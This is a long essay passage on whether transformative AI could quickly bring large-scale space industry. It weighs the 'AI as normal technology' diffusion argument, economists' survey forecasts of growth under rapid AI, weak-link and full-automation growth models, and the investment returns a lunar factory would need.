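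Their main example is medicine. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, while sceptics answer that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but ask whether regulators and researchers could speed them up, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. This affects how to use the thesis as a forecast, because if people can widen a bottleneck, the delay it causes depends on how much they want to. A delay of decades under today's rules could become much shorter under new ones. The delay could also last longer than the technology warrants. For example, Kapoor and colleagues mention people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

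### Whether the authors accept the premise

These arguments are evidence about space industry only if they still apply once AI can do most human work, and Kapoor and Narayanan have hedged about that case. In 2025 they accepted that AI capabilities would probably increase indefinitely. But they rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff, considered the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and said they did not know what would come after the advanced AI they were describing. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity of that kind.

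However, in his note on the Anthropic chart, Narayanan predicted that even automating 100% of tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a discontinuity. AI would take over everything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people would do the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He also thinks this human bottleneck is worth keeping because it lets people stay in control. So he accepts something close to transformative AI, at least for desk work, but denies that it would leave people with little to do.

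Some readers doubt that "normal" is the right word for AI. The forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee AI systems that could take over most of a chief executive's big decisions. The objection to the word is fair, but it doesn't undermine the claim about pace, because a chief executive with perfect advice still has to wait for suppliers, customers and officials.

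A bigger difficulty is deciding when the decades of diffusion begin. Past technologies took decades to spread after their invention, and large language models have already been invented. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that AI gains many of its abilities through use. Narayanan told the World Bank that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. If that is right, AI could not do most human work until it had spent years in workplaces, and by then much of its diffusion would already have happened. The 2025 thesis would therefore imply that transformative AI arrives late and that the lag afterwards is fairly short, which is the reverse of what people usually cite it for. Only the 2026 version, in which capabilities advance quickly and institutions adapt slowly, clearly implies a long lag after transformative AI.

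### What critics say

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) summarises the opposing view that superintelligence would transform the world very shortly after it arrived, even though electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, made a similar argument in a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan. He was surprised that they barely mentioned recursive self-improvement, which he considers central to the disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan responded in the guide that the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

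The critics' best answer is that AI could remove adoption delays without improving its own design. The review of AGI forecasting describes how very capable systems might adapt themselves to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, while commercial and military competition pushed everyone to hurry. The comparison with electricity fails here because a capable AI, unlike a motor, could redesign the factory around itself, retrain the workers and write the permit application. It would therefore remove most of the delay that comes from people not knowing how to use a new technology.

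Advanced AI would not remove delays caused by people's power to refuse. A planning board can turn down an excellent application, and a union or rival firm can take the applicant to court. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), likewise deny that human-level AI promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". It is hard to judge from history how long people would keep refusing a technology that worked very well and that rival countries were already using.

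*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a long critical response to the 2025 essay, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people's wish that it were true. That may explain the essay's readership, but it doesn't help estimate how long adoption will lag behind capability.

### Which limits would reach the Moon

The argument about pace does not cover space, and neither do the authors' later additions to it, so any date for space industry drawn from it is an inference. The table lists the main speed limits, with a judgement of how each would affect an uncrewed factory on the Moon.

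| Speed limit | How it works on Earth | Likely effect on a lunar factory (inferred) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research fashions | Researchers neglect unpopular ideas | Weak, unless AI systems all favour the same ideas |
| Reliability | Products fail in conditions that tests missed | Strong: few machines have worked on the Moon for long |
| Learning from use | Products improve as people use them | Strong at first: there are no lunar factories to learn from |
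| Learning curves | Users change their habits slowly | Weak: robots have no old habits and the staff is small |
| Safety | Developers hold back where errors injure people | Weak on the Moon, strong at launch |
| Reorganisation | Firms rebuild workflows and buildings | Weak for a new plant, stronger for its suppliers |
| Laws and customs | Officials, courts and voters must agree | Strong for launches, weaker for work on the surface |

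Limits that come from human habits mostly no longer apply, though hardware and the need for permission still slow adoption. Even the hardware limits are different on the Moon, because robots there can fail without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars took two decades largely because they had to be safe around people. A malfunctioning excavator in a lunar crater endangers nobody, so a company could send hundreds of robots before it trusted any of them, and let most of them fail.

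Distance and waiting would slow the cycle of building and testing. In each round, engineers would have to build machines, launch them and run them until dust and temperature swings exposed their weak points. If a working factory took eight rounds of 18 months each, developing it would take 12 years. If AI halved the length of each round and good simulations halved the number of rounds, it would take three years. These figures are made up, but a serious estimate would need both the number of rounds and the shortest time in which a fault can appear. More intelligence would probably reduce the number of rounds more than that minimum time.

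The diffusion argument applies much better to space industry that serves Earth than to industry that supplies only itself. An orbital plant that made goods for people on Earth would face nearly every limit in the table. If it made drugs, as Varda hopes to, it would have to satisfy drug regulators and doctors as well as launch authorities, and its capsules would have to land near people. A lunar factory that made parts for more lunar factories would have no outside customers to persuade.

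### One builder instead of millions

The main objection to using diffusion theory here is that it describes many people who each decide whether to change what they do. Electrification required thousands of factory owners to change how they worked, and office computers required millions of clerks to do so. A lunar factory might require only one company or government. After that, growth would need no further adopters, because the owner's robots would build more robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

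*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter in May 2026, similarly concedes that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore base their case about misuse on other grounds, such as society's ability to defend itself. The same logic applies to industrialists, because other people's habits matter less when a few people can act directly on the world.

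Determined builders have sometimes moved fast. *The Illusion of Constant Acceleration*, a blog post, cites Ukraine's drone industry and Tesla's electric cars, and it attributes the Apollo programme's success as much to focus and urgency as to technology. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in 1961, and astronauts landed in 1969. These are hand-picked successes, and the post itself contrasts Apollo with Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme. Unlike electrification, Apollo also depended on a single customer that could end it. The American government lost interest, and the last crew left the Moon in 1972.

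The objection also doesn't account for demand. Customers would have to buy more than a trillion dollars of output a year, which is more than any company sells today. One firm could build solar power stations in orbit, but grid operators in many countries would have to connect to them. It could also build orbital data centres, but demand for their computing would depend on how quickly other firms adopted AI, a process that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to be slow. AI developers might buy a lot of computing for their own research in the meantime. But a business that sells to the whole economy depends on adoption across the economy, even if a single company makes the product.

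Only a space industry that kept reinvesting its output in its own growth would avoid being held back by slow adoption. But private investors would have little reason to start one before Earth ran short of energy or building sites, and Earth wouldn't reach that point until a great many utilities, landowners, town councils and voters had accepted new industry. Slow adoption on Earth could therefore delay space industry even if the first lunar factory needed only one owner.

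Local objections could also push factories off Earth, but that effect is probably smaller, because a company that could not get permission in one country would try another country, a desert, or a barge at sea long before it tried the Moon.

### What a lone builder would still need

Someone who accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument could also reply that even a single owner would depend on others. A lunar factory would need chipmakers, engine builders, launch sites, insurers and licensing officials, each working at its own speed, and the project could move no faster than the slowest of them. Economists study this as the problem of weak links.

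Launching is the clearest case. Handmer's terawatt of satellites a year would take one launch every eight minutes. For each one, air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft out of the rocket's path, using the equipment that the guide cites as an example of failed modernisation. A launch company can build more rockets and pads with its own robots, but it can't replace the air traffic system, and airlines would fight for the airspace. The company might instead launch from ships in empty parts of the ocean, at some extra cost.

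Insurers would be cautious because they set prices from records of past losses, and there are no lunar factories yet to provide those records. Until several plants had run for some years, cover would be expensive or unavailable, and lenders who insisted on it would wait. A very rich company could do without lenders and carry the risk itself. It could also make many of its own parts, as SpaceX does, and AI would make this easier by supplying expertise that firms now buy from specialists. But for each supplier it replaced, the company would first have to build another factory.

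Experience is harder to buy or replace. If AI learns by doing, as Narayanan says, even an excellent AI would start with little knowledge of how bearings wear or furnaces clog on the Moon, and could learn the rest only from machines operating there. One owner with a thousand robots would at least learn faster than a thousand owners with one robot each, because the single owner could share every lesson with the whole fleet overnight. Diffusion on Earth lacks this advantage because competing firms keep their lessons to themselves.

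For a private company that sells to customers on Earth, these needs make a delay of a decade or more after transformative AI quite plausible. The case is much weaker for a government, because a large state can own its launch sites, bear its own losses, close its own airspace and write its own licences. If it feared that a rival would reach the best lunar sites first, it might do all this within a few years. The pace would then depend more on how long its machines took to fail and improve than on anyone's willingness to adopt them. Governments can be slow to buy, though, and a state would need to keep paying through several budgets and perhaps several elections before its factory produced anything of value.

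## Economists' forecasts for a world with very capable AI

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that slow adoption will hold back AI's effects, but that kind of argument can't establish by how much. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to estimate how fast the American economy would grow if AI became very capable within a few years. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants about eight hours on average.

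The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. Most of the results combine the two AI groups as "AI experts". The team contacted 4,866 experts and kept answers from 121. Only two of the economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other famous names. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American ones. This lowered the economists' main long-run forecast from 4.0% growth to 3.5%.

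### Three versions of 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance programmer and finishes years of research in days, weeks or months, and robots in advanced factories can do every task, including those that need the most dexterity.

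An AI system counted as able to do a task only if it was about as reliable as a professional and cost no more than the professional's salary. The rapid scenario is therefore very close to transformative AI.

Respondents were told that the survey's scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it. Regulation, social norms and slow integration could all keep capable systems out of use. Each growth forecast for the rapid scenario therefore assumes that AI reaches the capabilities described and includes whatever adoption delay the respondent expected. Most other growth forecasts combine beliefs about how capable AI will become with beliefs about its effects.

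### Growth in the rapid scenario

The American economy grew by 2.4% a year in the five years to 2025. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of 3.3% a year from 2025 to 2029 and 3.5% from 2045 to 2049. The table shows all the groups' forecasts for the later period. The chances are averages, the growth figures are medians, and the last column shows the range from the median low forecast to the median high one. Respondents saw a 10% chance that growth would fall below their low forecast and a 10% chance that it would exceed their high one.

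| Group | Chance of the rapid scenario | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | Growth in 2045–49, rapid scenario | Low to high, rapid scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

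In the economists' rapid scenario, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes the American economy 25% larger by 2050 than they actually expect. But the median economist thinks an economy with robots better than people at most physical work would still grow a little more slowly than during the post-war boom, when growth averaged 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. The population was growing faster then, so growth per person could still be higher in the rapid scenario. No group's median forecast was close to 30% a year, the rate that writers on "explosive growth" discuss.

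A minority of forecasters expect much faster growth than the medians. For the late 2040s, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or higher, and a quarter of the economists gave 4.5% or higher.

The surveyed economists are also cautious compared with other writers on AI and growth, though not the most cautious. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes views ranging from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American output over ten years to the view that world output could grow by more than 30% a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, includes an extreme scenario with output 32% higher by 2030. The surveyed economists' forecasts imply an economy about 6.5% larger in 2030 under rapid AI progress than under slow progress.

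### Why they expect so little

Economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven adoption. Many pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change, or shortages of energy, chips and data centres. One economist observed that many uses of AI never show up in measured output, because nobody pays for them or they make a service cheaper. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself damage the economy, through unrest, war or a mass exit from work.

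According to a summary of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several economists also doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. The lack of precedent is a reasonable starting point for an ordinary forecast, but a weaker one here because the scenario assumes machines that are also unprecedented.

Only some of these reasons apply to space industry. Shortages of energy and chips would slow a robotic factory on the Moon, at least while it depended on suppliers on Earth, but an ageing population and low immigration would have little effect.

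### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham, who had compared earlier forecasts, argued that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they disagree about how good AI will get. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They pooled the economists' forecasts for growth in 2045–49 and split the total variation into parts. About 75% was each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and another 5% was uncertainty about which scenario would occur. The rest was disagreement between people, with 19.4% of the total coming from different growth forecasts for the same scenario and only 0.3% from different odds for the scenarios.

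However, the last figure could hardly have been large, because the odds of rapid AI matter to a growth forecast only if rapid AI would change growth a lot, and most of these economists thought it would add about one percentage point. The odds matter more in an example in the paper's appendix, where two imaginary forecasters expect growth of 6% to 8% with rapid AI and about 2% without it, but disagree about how likely rapid AI is. Their disagreement about the odds contributes 11% of the variation, and their disagreement about the effects contributes 3%. So the finding is correct for the economists surveyed, but it partly reflects their view that capable AI would not change growth very much.

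It also means that news of faster AI progress should not change their growth forecasts much. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts who regularly answer questions about AI, provides a rough test. It answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. The panel's median economist put the chance of the rapid scenario at 20%, twice the median in the main survey, but forecast growth of only 4.0% under it for the late 2040s. Computer scientists on the panel forecast 5.5%. The two samples differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of later news.

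### From growth to a date for space industry

The questionnaire, which Karger and colleagues print in full, has no question about space, so the subject came up only when respondents raised it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of those who expected the highest growth wondered whether expansion into outer space would count as American output. Any date for space industry inferred from the survey therefore needs an extra assumption about how fast the space sector would grow.

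A short formula shows how much depends on that assumption. Let s be off-world industry's share of world output today and S the share it has to reach. If the sector grows at a yearly rate g and the world economy at a rate w, the sector's share is multiplied each year by (1+g)/(1+w). After T years it is s × ((1+g)/(1+w))^T. Setting this equal to S and taking logarithms gives the wait:

T = ln(S/s) / ln((1+g)/(1+w))

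Suppose off-world industry now produces $1 billion a year, a generous assumption given the Space Foundation's figures, and world output is $117 trillion. That is slightly more than the $115 trillion used earlier, but the difference changes the results by less than a year. Off-world industry would then have to raise its share 1,170-fold to reach 1% of world output.

The table shows how long the wait would be at four growth rates for off-world industry. The lowest, 5.5%, is about how fast the AI experts expect the whole American economy to grow in the rapid scenario. The second, 12%, is how fast the whole space economy grew in 2025. The third, 30%, lies between the Space Foundation's two figures for servicing, assembly and manufacturing in space. The highest, 100%, matches the pace of the first robot doublings that Davidson and Hadshar expect on Earth.

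| Yearly growth of off-world industry | Wait if the world economy grows 3% a year | Wait if it grows 5.3% a year | Wait at 3%, starting from $100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.5% | 295 years | About 3,700 years | 391 years |
| 12% | 84 years | 115 years | 112 years |
| 30% | 30 years | 34 years | 40 years |
| 100% | 11 years | 11 years | 14 years |

The wait for large-scale space industry lasts centuries only if the space sector grows little faster than the world economy. With the world economy growing at 3% a year, the wait exceeds 100 years only if the space sector grows by less than about 10.5% a year. When the two growth rates are close, small changes in the assumptions can change the wait greatly, as in the table's jump from 295 years to 3,700, but they hardly matter when the space sector grows much faster.

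The survey provides, at best, an estimate of overall economic growth, and only for one country. It doesn't estimate how fast space industry would grow. Concluding from "3.5% growth even with rapid AI" that space industry is centuries away assumes that it would grow at nearly the same rate as the rest of the economy. Successful new industries rarely grow that slowly in their early decades. Off-world industry might not succeed, but the evidence for that would have to come from its costs and customers.

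A growth rate also describes an industry this small poorly, because one decision could change its size abruptly. If a government built lunar plants that produced $10 billion a year, the starting share would be ten times larger and the wait at 12% growth would be 27 years shorter. If nobody built a working plant for twenty years, every figure in the table would increase by twenty years.

### Space industry inside a 3.5% forecast

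An economist could forecast growth of 3.5% and still expect large-scale space industry by 2050, because an industry producing 1% of world output would be too small to show up clearly in the growth rate. Suppose off-world industry grew by 47% a year and reached that size in 20 years. In the last five years it would rise from about 0.17% of world output to 1%, adding less than 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth. If all of it counted as American output, it would add about 0.6 points a year to American growth. Both effects are small compared with the economists' range for the rapid scenario, which is six points wide.

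The survey does give the slow view some indirect support, because slow growth would delay the point when energy or sites run short on Earth and private firms have a reason to leave. If energy use grew at the economists' 3.5% a year, the ten doublings that the forum commenter allowed before sunlight runs short would take about 200 years. At the AI experts' 5.3%, they would take about 134. This argument supports a timescale of centuries better than applying the growth rate directly to space industry does, because it explains why the industry might stay small. But it applies only to firms that leave because of shortages on Earth, not to governments racing for lunar sites or companies that find it cheaper to run computers in orbit.

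### How seriously respondents took the rapid scenario

The economists may not have fully thought through the rapid scenario, which they gave a one-in-seven chance of happening. Their other answers for it describe an economy surprisingly like today's. In 2050, two decades after AI has overtaken people at most kinds of work, they expect 55% of adults to still be in the labour force, unemployment to be 6%, and generative AI to assist with 62% of working hours. These answers are consistent with very slow adoption, but also with respondents having started from today's economy and adjusted it a little.

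Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey's web page displayed prominently beside the questions. They also found that respondents who departed from the scenario most often assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Some of the "rapid AI" forecasts may therefore describe a world with excellent software but mediocre robots. This matters a great deal for space, where people can't step in to do the manual work.

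The growth questions also skip the fifteen years when a boom would be most likely if the rapid scenario came true. The scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the first question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, so it mostly measures growth before very capable AI. The next question covers 2045–49. One economist pointed out that AI would raise growth most while firms were adopting it. If they had finished by 2045, growth in 2045–49 would be much lower. A respondent could therefore have expected very rapid growth in the 2030s and still entered a modest figure for 2050.

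Some respondents did take the scenario seriously. One economist expected growth in the rapid scenario to be unlike anything in history, but thought natural resources, politics and how much people can consume would limit it to around 20% a year. A few people entered minus 100% as their low forecast, which in this survey meant the end of human economic activity. The AI experts, who are less likely to have found the scenario strange, still gave a median forecast of only 5.3%. That makes it hard to dismiss the low forecasts as just a failure of imagination, although half of these experts study policy rather than build AI.

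The survey is therefore decent evidence that well-informed people expect slow adoption to greatly dampen the economic effects of capable AI, but it is only weak evidence about what would happen if robots could do most physical work.

If the world economy grows much faster than the respondents expect, space industry could take longer to reach 1% of world output, even while it expanded faster in absolute terms. If the world economy grew by 30% a year, an off-world industry that doubled every year would need about 16 years to reach 1%, compared with 11 years if the world economy grew by 3%. An off-world industry that grew by 30% a year would never reach 1%. But after 16 years, the industry that doubled every year would be producing about $86 trillion a year, nearly three quarters of what the whole world produces today.

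## Growth models, bottlenecks and the cost of capital

Economists in the survey could enter a figure such as 3.5% without explaining it. Economists who build growth models have to write down every step, and their results vary far more than the survey answers. In one model from 2026, US economic growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075 under one set of assumptions, while incomes become infinite around 2060 under another. The outcome depends mostly on how long essential tasks stay slow after machines have taken over the rest.

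### How one slow task holds back the others

Economists call such a task a weak link. The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), illustrates it with computers. The computing power on a desk today is about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting there is nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

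A simple version of the argument fits in one formula:

Y = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + … + aₙ/xₙ)

Y is output, xᵢ is productivity at task i, and aᵢ is the task's weight. The weights add up to one, so if productivity is 1 at every task, output is 1 too. Each weight is like the share of a working day that the task takes up. Doubling productivity at a task halves the time it takes, and infinite productivity reduces that time to zero, but the other tasks take as long as before. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks with 90% of the weight, the sum falls from 1 to 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

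A tenfold increase in output is far short of infinite, but still large. If it took 20 years, the economy would grow by about 12% a year, more than three times the rate the median economist in the survey expected with rapid AI progress. Weak links limit how far output can rise, but they make growth slow only if they are severe or if automation itself takes a long time.

The result also depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The formula above applies when σ is 0.5. For any σ below 1, if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). If s is 90%, output rises by a factor of about 2.7 when σ is 0.3 and 1,000 when σ is 0.75. When σ reaches 1, the remaining tasks no longer limit output, and it becomes infinite.

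### One model with two futures

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3 in a full model of the American economy. Firms can use people or machines for each task, and they switch when machines become cheaper. Switching brings no gain at first, because the two cost the same at that moment, but gains follow as machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of the productivity growth since then.

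Before running the full model, they try two extreme cases. In the first, software becomes infinitely productive. Because software accounts for about 2% of American output, this would raise output by less than 1%. In the second, machines become infinitely productive at all the work people could do remotely on a computer, which they put at a third of output. This raises output by only about 18%. Physical work is unchanged, so the second case roughly describes an economy with highly capable AI but no better robots.

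In the full model, automation also speeds up research, which improves the machines and leads to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. If instead all machines improve as fast as computers have, annual growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and then explodes, unless people must always do some essential tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides for a talk in May, Jones raised growth in the fast scenario to 13%, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040. The post itself predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

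The slow version is less pessimistic than it looks, because its growth rate eventually approaches 19% a year, although this takes a very long time. It also assumes that machines take over work at their historical pace, rather than starting from transformative AI, so the 2.5% figure is weak evidence about what would happen once AI could do most jobs.

Nobody has kept records of which tasks firms automated and when, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. They call this measurement "heroic". When they halve the estimated automation rates, the lower bound on the machines' lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The projected dates depend on these estimates, although the weak-link logic does not.

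Acemoglu's low estimate comes from an earlier and simpler calculation in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from the finding that 20% of American work, measured by wages, was exposed to AI. He assumed that firms could profitably use AI for 23% of that work and would save 14.4% of its cost. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, which he cut to 0.53% because some of the exposed tasks are hard for AI to learn. He left out robotics. He also left out AI's effect on science, because he did not expect large advances within ten years.

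Acemoglu's estimate has changed little since. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that he expected a gain of about 0.55%. But he added that really huge gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near. His estimate therefore describes a decade without transformative AI, and people who cite it against a fast expansion after such AI arrives are applying it to a case he excluded.

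### Which links would hold back a lunar factory

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may go on doing for decades: sitting with a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal, playing professional sport, and rewiring a renovated building. A lunar factory would need wiring and perhaps some negotiation, but it would not need childcare. A weak link in the whole economy is therefore not always a weak link in space industry, so a growth model that includes every service people buy on Earth may overstate how much a shortage of human workers would slow a robotic mine.

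Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He argues that once AI can do all economically valuable work, the economy automates all the bottlenecks, and people may keep some supplementary jobs without slowing growth. Output then grows with computing power. If Restrepo is right, parents could still want human teachers, for example, without slowing the growth of industry on the Moon.

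Space industry also has weak links that these models mostly leave out. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a task is a weak link because people do it and people improve slowly, so replacing the people fixes it. But the time a bearing takes to wear out in lunar dust doesn't depend on how fast anyone works. Suppose a lunar programme takes 20 years, and a fifth of that time is spent waiting for hardware to fail. Infinitely fast AI and robots would cut the programme to four years. If waiting took up half the time, they would cut it only to ten. These shares are invented, but a real estimate would need to include the time that would remain if all the work were instantaneous.

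High returns also draw effort towards weak links. Jones points out in his slides that scarce tasks earn the most. If hardware tests were the last obstacle to a trillion-dollar industry, thousands of engineers, human or AI, would look for ways to shorten them.

### Models in which machines do everything

The opposite result appears when machines can replace all labour, including the labour that makes machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give the simplest version:

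Y = AK + BL

K is the stock of machines, L is labour, and B is how productive people are. A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Because the two terms are added together, a shortage of people no longer limits what machines can produce. If A stays constant, output grows exponentially for as long as owners keep reinvesting. If research raises A, the growth rate rises too. In their example, a robot population doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

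The weak-link formula also produces explosive growth if automation is complete. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at another 1% of tasks, by weight, each year. Output first doubles after 50 years, when half the tasks are automated. Near the end, it doubles in a single year as automation rises from 98% to 99%. Erdil and Besiroglu reason similarly in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argue that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so it is difficult to construct a scenario with full automation and no explosion. They also consider the reply that full automation could take so long that the gains arrive gradually. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, if AI that can broadly replace human labour exists.

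Explosive growth may not require full automation. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the note on the industrial explosion, also worked with Halperin and colleagues on *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), which models an economy where better technology in one field helps research in others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation that fully automates software research but only 5% of other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, but Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that it will.

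The table shows how each model treats physical work. None of these results is about space.

| Model | Physical work | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Leaves out robotics | Productivity up by at most 0.66% in ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace | Machines take over tasks as fast as in the past | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace | All machines improve as fast as computers have | Almost 10% growth by 2040, then an explosion |
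| Restrepo | Computing power can do all valuable work | Growth follows computing power |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines replace all labour and build more machines | Explosive growth, unless resources limit it |
| Davidson and colleagues | 5% automation outside software research | Infinite growth within six years |

A model that predicts infinite income has probably left something out, most obviously natural resources, which Trammell and Korinek examine. If a constant 5% of income goes to land and other fixed resources, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1% a year would give growth of 20% a year. If nothing can substitute for the scarce resource, it eventually stops growth, and its owners' share of income rises towards 100%.

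That last case matters for space because it creates the customers that Handmer and Weinersmith could not find. When energy or land accounts for most of the world's income, a company that can supply more of it from orbit can make a lot of money. Trammell and Korinek don't expect this soon. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. A five-thousandfold increase is a little over twelve doublings, two more than the forum commenter allowed.

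*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that includes several bottlenecks, leaves out rules that might reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and lawyer. That omission probably matters less for the Moon than for most places. Anyone building there would still need money, and the growth models mostly assume that savers will provide it.

### What a distant payoff must earn

Investors value money they will receive later less than money they have now, because they could invest today's money elsewhere. If they require a yearly return of r, a project that costs C today and makes a single payment after T years must pay C × (1 + r)^T. At a required return of 10%, a $100 billion lunar plant that pays only in year 20 must therefore pay about $673 billion. If it instead paid a yearly profit forever, starting in year 21, it would need to earn about $67 billion a year.

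| Yearly return required | Payment needed in year 10 | Payment needed in year 20 | Payment needed in year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $163 billion | $265 billion | $432 billion |
| 10% | $259 billion | $673 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 20% | $619 billion | $3.8 trillion | $24 trillion |

AI could help just by saving time. If it cut the wait from 20 years to ten, the payment required for a 10% annual return would drop by more than 60%, even if the plant cost the same.

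Technical risk, by contrast, raises the required payment. If the plant has only a one-in-five chance of working, a success must also pay for four failures, which takes the payment to almost $3.4 trillion. No sensible investor would risk the whole $100 billion at once on those odds. Suppose a $2 billion pilot plant could show within five years whether the design works. Investors would then build the full plant only if the pilot succeeded, and the payment they needed would fall to about $780 billion, though they would receive it in year 25 instead of year 20.

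The need for pilot plants may be the most realistic way finance slows space industry. Pilots make risky projects affordable, but they take years, and a complicated plant might need several in a row. Very capable AI would shorten the design work between pilots and might predict some failures without building anything, but investors might still want to see each pilot run for just as long.

Investors may also delay projects that would already make money if they expect equipment to get cheaper. Suppose a plant costs $100 billion now, takes no time to build, and would be worth $150 billion to its owner on opening. Building today yields a gain of $50 billion. But if the equipment gets 20% cheaper each year, the owner does better by waiting four years, when the plant costs about $41 billion. The gain is then $109 billion, worth about $74 billion today at a 10% discount rate. If equipment halved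 in price every year, the best wait would be only two or three years, because the price would soon have little further to fall. Waiting for cheaper equipment explains delays of a few years much better than delays of decades.

Waiting for equipment to get cheaper also works only if someone else brings the price down. Factories on Earth would make ordinary robots cheaper even if nobody went to the Moon, so a space company could wait for those. But bearings that survive lunar dust will not get much cheaper until somebody buys a lot of them. If every company waits for another to go first, the price stays high, and a government or a very patient, wealthy investor may have to place the early orders. A race for scarce lunar sites would also discourage waiting, because a company that held out for a cheaper plant could lose its site to a competitor.

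### The money already going into AI

Even so, investors are now putting trillions of dollars into an unproven industry, AI. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had promised more than $3 trillion in future spending (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The $100 billion lunar plant would cost about 3% of that.

Private investment in space was $5.9 billion in 2024, about one five-hundredth of the AI commitments. The comparison is crude because the space figure covers one year, while the AI total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Still, the gap is so large that a modest shift in investors' preferences could transform space companies' budgets. A successful company might not need investors. Starlink's yearly revenue, before costs, is more than $10 billion, which already exceeds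 all private investment in space in 2024.

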